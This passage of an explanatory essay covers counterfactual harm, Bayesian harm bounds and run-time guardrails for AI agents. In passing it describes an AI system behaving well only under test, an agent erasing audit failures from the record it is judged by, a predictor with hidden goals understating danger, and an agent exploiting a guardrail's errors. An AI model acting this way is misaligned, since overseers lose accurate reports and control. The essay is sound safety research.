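1. **Abduction.** The agent uses what it observed to update the probabilities of the background variables. The logs were needed with probability 0.10 / 0.145 = 0.69. M stays at 0.20, because deleting the logs gave no evidence about the archive.
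2. **Action.** It replaces the equation for A with "A = archive".
3. **Prediction.** It runs the changed equations with the updated probabilities.

| Conditions that night | Probability before the event | Probability after the failure | Chance that archiving would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit needed the logs, did not break by itself | 0.095 | 0.655 | 0.2 |
| Audit broke by itself, did not need the logs | 0.045 | 0.310 | 1 |
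| Both | 0.005 | 0.034 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the last two columns gives 0.655 × 0.2 + 0.310 + 0.034, or 0.476 using the unrounded values. This is the probability that the audit would still have failed, and it is almost seven times the 0.069 calculated beforehand.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of nights. In 1,000 typical nights, the audit would fail on 145 with deletion and on 69 with archiving. All 69 are among the 145, because in this model any condition that makes the audit fail with archiving also makes it fail with deletion. Since the audit failed after the deletion, this night was one of the 145, and the probability that it would also have failed with archiving is 69 / 145, or 0.476.

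The failure is therefore no reason to consider archiving riskier in general. For a new and unrelated night, the risk is again 0.069. If the next audit has the same needs as the failed one and everything else is fresh, the risk is 0.181, because the 0.69 carries over. The 0.181 is an ordinary forecast from updated beliefs and involves no counterfactual.

The same steps show whether the deletion mattered. If the agent had waited, the audit would have failed only if it broke by itself, which now has probability 0.345. The deletion was therefore necessary for the failure with probability 0.655, which statisticians call the probability of necessity. Oberst and Sontag compare it to the legal test for medical malpractice of whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the doctor's breach of the standard of care.

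### Two models that agree on every experiment

The main objection to this method is that no experiment can fully check its answers. Suppose X is 1 if a patient takes a drug, Y is 1 if the patient survives, and U is a fair coin that stands for everything else about the patient. In one model, Y = U and the drug does nothing. In the other, Y = X xor U, so the drug saves every patient who would have died without it and kills every patient who would have survived. Both models predict that half the patients survive with or without the drug, so a randomized trial that records only X and Y can't tell them apart.

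| Coin U | Inert drug: untreated | Inert drug: treated | Reversing drug: untreated | Reversing drug: treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |
| 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive, so a trial of any size would give the same result for either drug. But the models disagree about whether an untreated patient who survived, and who must therefore have U = 1, would also have survived with the drug. She certainly would have if the drug is inert, and certainly would not have if it reverses each patient's outcome.

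Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate a related gap with two models of a disease. The models agree on the effects of both available treatments, but disagree about which is better once another drug fixes the patient's blood pressure. In one model the treatments then succeed with probability 0.2 and 0.8, and in the other with 0.8 and 0.4. An experiment that fixed blood pressure would settle which treatment is better, but no experiment could settle the question about the surviving patient. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot work out from an agent's behaviour alone how harmful its actions are according to its internal model.

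An agent therefore cannot get counterfactuals from experience alone, however many experiments it runs. It also has to know or assume something about the mechanism. This is easier with software, because an engineer can read the audit program and confirm that it fails when a file is missing. The audit's error log may even show which fault occurred, and replaying the recorded run can sometimes hold the background conditions fixed.

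### Bounds and added assumptions

Without a trusted mechanism, the agent can still calculate a range for the answer. Suppose it knows only that deletion ruins 14.5 percent of audits and archiving ruins 6.9 percent. The share of nights on which both would fail must then be between 0 and 0.069. So, given that deletion failed, the probability that archiving would also have failed is between 0 and 0.476. The model's answer is at the top of this range. The probability would be 0 if archiving failed only on nights when deletion would have worked, for instance because compressing the logs sometimes crashed the audit.

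The range can be narrow enough to be useful. By the same reasoning, the probability that the audit would have failed had the agent waited is between 0 and 0.345. The owner can therefore conclude from failure rates alone that the deletion was necessary for the failure with probability at least 0.655. In the coin example, however, the bounds are 0 and 1.

Assuming monotonicity narrows the range to a single figure. In this example, monotonicity means that archiving never fails on a night when deletion would have succeeded. The two failure rates then give 0.069 / 0.145 = 0.476 without any further knowledge of the mechanism. Oberst and Sontag call monotonicity plausible but untestable.

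Monotonicity applies only when there are two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag show what can go wrong when there are more. In their example, one action leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and another with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the first action is taken and outcome 2 occurs, one model that fits these probabilities implies that the other action would have led to outcome 3. This is odd, because the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Another model fits them equally well but implies that the other action would have led to outcome 4.

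They propose a rule, counterfactual stability, that excludes the odd answer. Another outcome can replace the one that happened only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than that of the outcome that happened. Here the factor is 1 for outcome 2, which happened, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could replace outcome 2.

Their Gumbel-max model obeys this rule. Each possible outcome j gets a score made up of the logarithm of its probability and a random number, and the outcome with the highest score occurs:

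Y = the j with the highest value of log p_j + g_j, where g_j = −log(−log u_j)

Each u_j is a random number between 0 and 1. This transformation turns it into a "Gumbel" variable, which makes each outcome occur with exactly its own probability. For a counterfactual, the agent keeps only the random numbers that would have produced the observed outcome. It then substitutes the other action's probabilities and checks which outcome has the highest score. In the four-outcome example, outcome 2 would still have happened with probability 0.77, and outcome 4 would have happened instead with probability 0.23.

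The Gumbel-max model gives 0.476 for the disk, because stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes. For the coin, it implies that the untreated survivor would also have survived with the drug, because the drug leaves her chances unchanged. This is the more natural answer, but it depends on the stability assumption. If a drug saved everyone who would have died without it and killed everyone who would have survived, the model would still fit the trial data perfectly but would give the wrong counterfactual outcome for every patient.

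Counterfactuals built on an assumption can still expose errors in a model. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a nearly optimal treatment policy. They then trained another policy on the records, but hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. Standard methods rated the new policy better than the original, though it was much worse. The average of the counterfactual outcomes was just as misleading.

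The individual cases were more useful. About 10 percent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose variable. A doctor with the patient's chart could spot this error, which did not show in the average. *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models* (Oberst, 2019) also applies the method to real sepsis records, and describes such counterfactuals as a model's "implicit belief" about what would have happened.

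### Counterfactuals for language-model agents

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each at random according to probabilities it calculates. This process closely fits the Gumbel-max model, so researchers first applied counterfactuals to the tokens. They inferred the random numbers behind the agent's text, changed the prompt, and regenerated the text with the same numbers.

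*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows how the token method can go wrong. In a text game, an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The method then predicts what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead. It makes "2" more likely because the agent wrote "2" when it met the bear. But in the lion scene, option 2 is to face the lion, so the agent's cautious choice raises the predicted probability of a bold one.

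Their method adds a variable for what the action means in its situation, such as "cautious" or "courageous". Abduction then works on the meaning instead of the token:

1. From the bear scene, the method infers the background conditions behind a cautious choice.
2. It uses them to predict whether the agent would be cautious or courageous in the lion scene.
3. It converts that prediction back into an action, weighting each option by its usual probability and by how well it fits the predicted meaning.

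Suppose that in the lion scene the agent would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and that only options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the predicted meaning is "cautious" with probability 1, the probabilities become 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The method needs only samples of the agent's output, so it also works on models whose internals are hidden. In tests on text games, short biographies and Reddit comments, Pona and colleagues found that the method's counterfactuals kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than those of the token method.

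However, the result depends on the meaning chosen for the variable. If the variable recorded whether the agent stays put or moves, the same hiding agent might lead to a different prediction for the lion. Pona and colleagues leave this choice to an expert or to a second language model and warn against categories that are too coarse or too fine.

An agent's actions also have effects outside the text, where conditions are usually unknown. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile-phone network from written instructions and reports back. They ask what the agent would have reported if the operator had asked for something else. The language model's random numbers are recorded, but the state of the radio signals and data traffic is not. They trained a neural network to infer these conditions from how the phone network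 behaved, then reran a simulator under the inferred conditions with the new instruction.

They compared this method with two others that did not use the original episode. One gave the new instruction to the network, and the other gave it to the simulator under fresh random conditions. The table gives each method's mean error in reconstructing the network's performance over 100 test cases.

| Method | Error in throughput | Error in delay |
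|---|---|---|
| Simulator with inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| New run on the network itself | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Simulator with fresh conditions | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The simulator with inferred conditions did better than a new run on the network itself. The new run had new traffic and interference, so its result described a typical episode, as the 0.069 does for the disk. Farzaneh and colleagues could measure these errors only because their "real" network was a more detailed simulator, which they could rerun with the same random seed. An operator of a physical network can't do this. Farzaneh and colleagues also offer a version that returns several possible reports, guaranteed with high probability to include at least one close to the truth. Calibrating it requires examples with known answers, so it also depends on having such a simulator.

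### Harm compared with a default action

An agent that can compare what happened with what would have happened can also measure harm in those terms. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action relative to a default action, such as giving no treatment. Harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, averaged over what might have happened. If the person would have been worse off, the harm is zero, and the difference counts as benefit. In symbols, the harm of action a with outcome y is

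h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_d = y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where d is the default action, y* runs over the outcomes it might have had, and U is the value of an outcome to the person. To estimate harm before acting, the agent averages h over the outcomes it expects.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction.

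| Share of all patients | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
| Net gain over no treatment | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average effect is the same, but only the risky treatment kills people who would have lived. A trial would not reveal this difference, because it measures only the recovery rates, which are compatible with a harm between 0 and 0.2 for either treatment. The harm of zero for the mild treatment follows from knowing that it cannot make anyone worse. The harm of 0.1 for the risky treatment also depends on the assumption that allergic patients are as likely as others to recover untreated.

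In the disk example, suppose that waiting is the default and that only the audit's result counts. Deletion does harm when the audit needs the logs and would not have failed on its own, so its expected harm is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. Archiving does harm only when both of those conditions hold and the audit fails to find the archived logs, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.095 = 0.019. These values equal the added risks in the opening section because, in this model, neither action makes an audit pass that would have failed if the agent had waited.

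Harm also differs from risk in the financial sense of variability. In another of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars, with an expected return of 100 dollars and a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain. An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20. An agent that penalises variability either multiplies the stake or, if its aversion is strong enough, cancels the investment, but it never makes the trade that adds 10 dollars. An agent that penalises harm strongly enough always makes that trade, because it leaves Alice better off whatever the market does.

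### Harm as causing a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, put causation at the centre instead. In their account, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a broader test of causation than "but for", which allows one to change the action while holding other facts as they actually were. Suppose the audit needed the deleted logs and stopped at one o'clock because they were missing, but an expired password would have stopped it at two. If the agent had waited, the audit would still have failed, so the deletion did no harm by Richens and colleagues' basic definition. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that the password did not stop this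 audit. Keeping the logs would then have saved the audit, so the deletion caused the failure and did harm. On this account, with a passed audit as the default, deletion has an expected harm of 0.10 instead of 0.095.

The difference is small here but can be large in other cases. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, and rebels would otherwise have killed everyone in the camp. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a version of their definition that ignores the action's effect on the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to ignore lets the modeller tailor the result.

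| Case | Richens and colleagues, basic definition | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mild and risky treatments | Harm 0% and 10% of patients | Harm 16% and 20% of patients |
| A car steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash | No harm compared with doing nothing | Harm, though the alternative was worse |
| An officer leaves a drowning soldier, whom snipers would have shot either way | No harm | Harm |

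The treatment figures come from *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which compares each treatment with every alternative and takes a cure as the default. Under the mild treatment 20 percent of patients die, and the risky one would have saved 80 percent of those, or 16 percent of all patients. The paper also criticises using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison. If guidelines require the mild treatment, it can be made the default, and a doctor who withholds it then does harm.

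The passenger might claim that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues can represent this claim by adding "alert the driver" to the car's options, which makes the dispute precise but does not settle it.

Richens and colleagues devised the case of the soldier to show that the broader test finds too much harm. One sniper shoots if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second shoots if he does not. The officer stays on the bank, so the first sniper never fires. With that fact held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death. In reality no rescue could have succeeded, because the first sniper would have fired. This seems a serious fault in a test for assigning responsibility, just as missing the drone's victims would be.

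For an agent choosing among many actions, the definition by Richens and colleagues is more practical. It needs only one comparison with one default, and it works with continuous quantities such as drug doses. The account by Beckers and colleagues may require a search through every combination of alternatives and fixed facts, which can take exponentially longer as variables are added. But they expect most real cases to involve few variables.

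### When ordinary forecasts are enough

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, reject counterfactuals for choosing treatments as "dangerously misguided". In their view, ordinary decision theory is enough. A doctor should forecast the outcome of each treatment and choose the best one, without asking what would have happened to the same patient under a different one.

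An agent that wants the best expected result doesn't need counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues themselves prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected value between an action and the default. That difference is 0.3 for both treatments, and the forecasts already contain that figure. The disk agent also needs no counterfactual to choose archiving, which has an expected loss of 8.9.

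Counterfactuals can change the choice when the agent gives harm extra weight. Richens and colleagues propose that it maximise

expected value − λ × expected harm

where λ is its "harm aversion". Any positive λ favours the mild treatment over the risky one. In the disk example, with all costs included, archiving has an expected benefit of 3.92 over waiting, mostly from avoiding the delay, and an expected harm of 1.82. The agent should archive if λ is below about 1.15 and wait if it is above. Even here forecasts are nearly enough, because with monotonicity the agent can calculate the harm from the ordinary failure rates. It needs more knowledge of the mechanism when an action saves some people and hurts others, as the risky treatment does.

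*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a counterfactual rule that gives extra weight to harm than under a rule based on ordinary forecasts. If the risky treatment were the only one available, an agent with λ above 3 would withhold it, and 50 patients in 100 would die instead of 20. Someone might accept this because they think killing is worse than letting die, but that is a moral judgement that cannot be derived from the causal model.

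Richens and colleagues offer a further argument for counterfactuals. They prove that for any objective based only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in the environment will make the agent choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains afterwards. This includes objectives that add a fixed penalty for deaths after the risky treatment. They assume that the person's preferences depend to some extent on outcomes, and they use their own definition of harm. They do not show that such a change in the environment is likely.

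A study of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole shows what harm aversion might achieve. Its model, fitted to trial data, predicts that a dose slightly below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90 percent and lose only 2 percent of the benefit. But the model assumes that the random part of a patient's response would have been the same at any dose. The trials cannot test this assumption, because each patient received only one dose at a time. The reduction in harm is therefore less certain than the loss of benefit, which follows from ordinary forecasts.

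Counterfactuals are hardest to avoid after something has gone wrong. To decide whether the agent's operator should pay for last night's audit, the owner needs the probability that the audit would have passed if the agent had waited, which is 0.655, rather than the average risk of deletion. Forecasts of the risk under each possible repair are enough if the owner only wants to know how to prevent future failures.

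## The case for bounding harm instead of forecasting it

Every forecast so far has relied on one model, which may be wrong. *ProbGuard* (2025), like SafePred, sets a threshold on a single estimate. It learns from recorded runs how an agent moves between states, and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below the threshold. If a danger never appeared in those runs, the estimate leaves it out, and a stricter threshold may not help. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* found that giving forecasts more influence over an agent did not steadily improve safety.

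Bengio, a machine-learning researcher and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that testing a system before release is not enough either, because tests are spot checks. Conditions in use may differ from test conditions, and an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. He wants a run-time check that calculates an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action and rejects the action if the bound is too high.

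### The most worried member of the committee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the data, and one theory is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if the member with the right theory is in the minority. The committee can avoid underestimating the danger by following its most worried member, whose estimate of harm can't be lower than the right one.

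Some theories fit the data better than others, so the method weights them. A theory here is a complete probability distribution over what the agent might observe. Its posterior is its probability given the data so far, which is proportional to

prior probability of the theory × probability of the data under the theory

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as an event that either happens or does not, but they leave its definition open. So designers could use either account of harm from the previous section if they reduced it to a yes-or-no test.

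Suppose the disk agent wants to delete a folder of old backups, and harm means that someone loses a file they need. The agent has three theories about the folder:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| A few people use it now and then | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| A monthly job depends on it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

An ordinary Bayesian forecast adds up the products and gives a risk of 0.071. This is below the threshold of 0.10, so the agent deletes the folder. But if a monthly job does depend on the folder, the risk is seven times the forecast.

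### A bound for independent data

In the simpler of their two settings, Bengio and colleagues assume that each observation is an independent draw from the same source. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound. Here it picks the monthly-job theory, so the bound is 0.5 and the agent leaves the folder in place.

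They prove (Proposition 3.3) that after enough observations this bound is never below the true risk. With independent data, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 and eventually stays above that of every rival. From then on, a rival can have a higher product than the true theory only if it predicts more harm.

The agent cannot tell from the proof when it has enough data for the bound to hold. Suppose the monthly job exists, but the data so far give that theory a posterior of only 0.02, and the other two 0.65 and 0.33. The product for the monthly job is then 0.010, and the products for the other two are 0.0065 and 0.0165. The agent therefore picks the theory of occasional use, which gives a bound of 0.05, a tenth of the true risk of 0.5.

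Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, because its observations depend on its past actions and its behaviour changes as it learns.

### A bound for changing data

For data that are not independent, Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of harm using a set of plausible theories. The agent ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

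With α = 0.2, the agent keeps the theory that nobody uses the folder. It also keeps the occasional-use theory, because 0.3 / 0.9 is 0.33, but drops the monthly-job theory, because 0.1 / 1.0 is 0.1. The bound is then 0.05, lower than the ordinary forecast.

A guarantee requires a smaller α. Proposition 4.5 applies if

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

where δ is the chance of failure that the designer accepts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the bound, at any time or for any action.

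The proof works because evidence rarely counts strongly against the true theory. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When the true theory generates the data, W does not rise on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. If the stock had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and selling at that price. The chance is therefore at most 5 percent, so with probability at least 95 percent, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior, and a small enough α keeps the true theory in the set.

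If the three theories have equal priors and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. The agent then keeps the monthly job and the bound is 0.5. With α = 0.2, the same proposition guarantees only about a 40 percent probability that the bound holds.

| Rule | Estimated risk | Delete at a threshold of 0.10? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | 0.071 | Yes | None |
| Plausible set, α = 0.2 | 0.05 | Yes | About 40% |
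| Plausible set, α = 0.016 | 0.5 | No | At least 95% |
| Highest product | 0.5 | No | After enough independent data |

If the posteriors are right, a monthly job depends on only one such folder in ten, so the guarantee makes the agent keep nine folders that it could have deleted at little risk. If the designer trusts the posteriors and wants the lowest expected loss, the agent should use the average. A bound makes sense when almost no benefit would justify the harm, or when the designer doubts the priors behind the average.

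### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit with 10 arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and the bandit has one secret list of the same kind. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and actual rewards vary around that mean. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the mean reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous.

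The agent knows all this except the secret list, which it gradually infers from the rewards. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail rejects every arm whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and the episode ends if no arms remain. The group ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several thresholds.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True risk, from the secret list | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
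| Average over theories | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds |
| Highest product | Very cautious, with few explosions and little reward |
| Plausible set | With α near 0, rejected almost every arm; with α near 1, rejected few and often exploded |

Even a guardrail that uses the true probability of harm fails at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks accumulate over many steps. If every step has a risk of 0.1, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 percent. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the threshold for each step would have to be about 0.002.

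The plausible set did not clearly beat the average. At middling values of α the two performed similarly, and each was sometimes better. A 95 percent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, because there are 1,024 possible secret lists, all equally likely at the start. An α that low makes the agent so cautious that it does almost nothing.

Larger values of α looked better than they were. The bound held far more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, where the agent needs a guardrail, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

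The experiment also tested averaging in its best case. The group drew the secret list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the average was the correct probability given the data. Bounds should help most when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test.

### If the right theory is missing

The guarantees fail if the true theory is not among those the agent considers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two biased ones. Suppose that harm occurs whenever the coin lands heads, and that the agent starts with equal priors on the probability of heads being 0.9 or 0.1. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by nine, and each head divides them by nine. Once there have been two more tails than heads, the odds are 81 to 1 and the posterior probability of the 0.9 theory is 0.012. With α = 0.02, the agent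 drops that theory and sets the bound at 0.1, though the true risk is 0.5. More data will not help, because the theory the agent favours will keep switching indefinitely.

One answer is to consider far more theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow any causal model that can be written in words, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that strongly favours short ones. The true theory is then probably included, but its prior is tiny. If each extra bit halves the prior, a 100-bit theory has a prior of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. Almost every theory that fits the data would then count as plausible, including some that predict harmless actions will be deadly.

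The 2024 paper lists this overcaution first among its open problems, and suggests that a mentor could reduce it by showing the agent which behaviour is harmless. The agent would also have to search for the most alarming plausible theory for every action, and a full theory of its surroundings is too large to handle. A neural network could approximate the search, but the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. Bengio hopes that more computing power will improve the estimates and tighten the bounds, so that safety would improve as AI systems grow more powerful.

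### When the agent can change the record

An agent usually learns about harm from a record that its own actions may change. Suppose the disk agent can edit the file that records audit failures. One theory predicts whether the audit fails, and another predicts whether the file shows a failure. While the file is accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

The agent considers deleting the logs and erasing any failure from the file. The risk is 0.145 if harm means that the audit fails, and 0 if harm means that the file shows a failure. If the two theories are equally probable, the average risk is about 0.073, which is below a threshold of 0.10, so an agent using the average would accept the action. The bound is 0.145, which exceeds the threshold, so an agent using the bound rejects it.

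Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will very probably keep both theories in the plausible set until the first false entry appears in the record. After that, the false entries count as evidence for the wrong theory, and the right one may drop out of the set. The agent must therefore avoid the first act of tampering, which it will do only if the right theory counts tampering, or what the tampering conceals, as harm.

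### LawZero's safety case

The bounds also depend on the estimator being honest. A system that can judge theories about the world might have acquired its own goals in training, and might understate a danger to achieve them. In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument about this problem for Scientist AI, a planned predictor that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems.

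LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the predictor's two main design choices. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, training rewards the predictor only for how well it explains the data, never for the effects of its answers in the world.

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. For an agent's actions, the comparison needs a safe default. If waiting is the default for the full disk, archiving raises the log-odds of a failed audit by 0.34 and deletion by 1.17, so a limit of 0.5 would permit archiving and block deletion. The guardrail uses probabilities averaged over theories instead of the worst-case maximum from the 2024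 paper, though a designer can add a safety margin.

Bengio and colleagues then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let through too much harm even with the guardrail in place. They group all possible predictors by their training error and prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

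The proof takes a few lines, and the main argument is about whether R and C are small. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous predictors. For R, they give the example of a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If a random predictor made each error independently with probability 0.01, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

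They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence still matters a great deal, because a predictor with one mistaken belief, for instance that flattery is harmless, could misjudge all 10,000 messages in the same way. Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could refute a low value of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

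The argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and agents that others build on top of the predictor. It also defines safety relative to what could be inferred from the training data, so the guardrail can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. Many acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk, as in the bandit, so Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that the total stays within limits. In November 2026, LawZero still described the guardrail as something it expected Scientist AI to provide.

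### Keeping a way out

LawZero's work belongs to the "guaranteed safe AI" research programme, which David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the programme needs a model of the world, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that checks actions against both. Engineers already build systems of this kind for smaller problems. Many of these systems use no probabilities and plan for the worst their environment could do.

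A shield is one such system. Its designers write a safety rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings, and a program uses them to calculate in advance which actions to allow in each situation. It allows an action only if the agent can still follow the rule afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that this works however complicated the agent is, because the shield needs only the agent's inputs and outputs.

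Reachability analysis applies the same idea to continuous quantities such as distance and speed. It gives each state s a value:

V(s) = the largest, over all ways of acting, of the smallest future distance to failure

If V(s) is negative, failure is already unavoidable. For example, a car might travel at 20 metres per second, need 40 metres to stop, and be able to change its action once a second. At 70 metres from a wall it can drive on, because a second later it will be 50 metres away and can still stop. At 50 metres it must brake, because another second would leave it only 30 metres, too little to stop. A check for collisions within the next second would find none at 50 metres, or even at 30.

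Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language-model agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They object that most guardrails only refuse dangerous actions, although a car that doesn't steer will still hit the obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model trained by trial and error in a simulator. It estimates the value of each action and, if the value is too low, substitutes an action that leads back to safety.

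In a driving simulation described only in text, ReGuard steered the car safely to its goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A version that could see the simulator's exact state succeeded in 85.2 percent of runs, and GPT-4o succeeded in 31.7 percent. Another guardrail, trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, often intervened too late for the car to recover.

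ReGuard shows that an agent can learn roughly where the point of no return lies, but a learned value function no longer provides a guarantee. ReGuard flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which it could not recover. It also needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues say many software agents lack.

Strict guarantees require a known model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court, 2025) offers a strict guarantee even when chance affects the outcome, but only if the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the environments of language-model agents do not meet this condition.

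### Checking the assumptions at run time

Designers who cannot completely model an agent's surroundings can instead work out which assumptions about those surroundings must hold for the agent to be safe, and have the agent check them. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proposed this under the name introspective environment modelling. It is introspective because the assumptions come from analysing the agent's own behaviour and sensors.

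Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, gives the example of a self-driving car passing a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. The self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second and has a braking distance of 40 metres. Seshia uses the braking distance and the width of the lanes to derive two conditions that together rule out a collision, without predicting whether any car will pull out. The nearest car must drift sideways at less than 1 metre per second, and the next one at less than 0.5. The others need no condition because they are beyond the braking distance. The self-driving car measures these speeds every few milliseconds and switches to a more cautious mode if either condition fails.

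The example also shows how easily such a derivation goes wrong. Seshia allows 2 seconds for the car to stop, but steady braking from 20 metres per second over 40 metres takes 4 seconds. The second car would have about twice as long to drift across, so its limit should be nearer 0.25. A monitor that checked the published limit would report no problem even after the guarantee had stopped holding.

Seshia calls the manual reasoning tedious and describes a way to automate it. A program models driving as a game against the surroundings and maps every way in which they could force a violation. It then finds the set of moves to rule out that has the lowest total penalty, considering only moves at least a given number of steps before the violation. The system monitors the assumption that these moves will not happen, and the lead time gives a human driver a chance to take over. In the test case, a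 car had to keep another car in view while a third could block the view, and the program derived three assumptions that gave one step of warning. The method requires a world divided into a manageable number of squares and a simple model of the sensors. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a different method for systems that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. It derives the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe, and checks at run time whether the outputs satisfy it.

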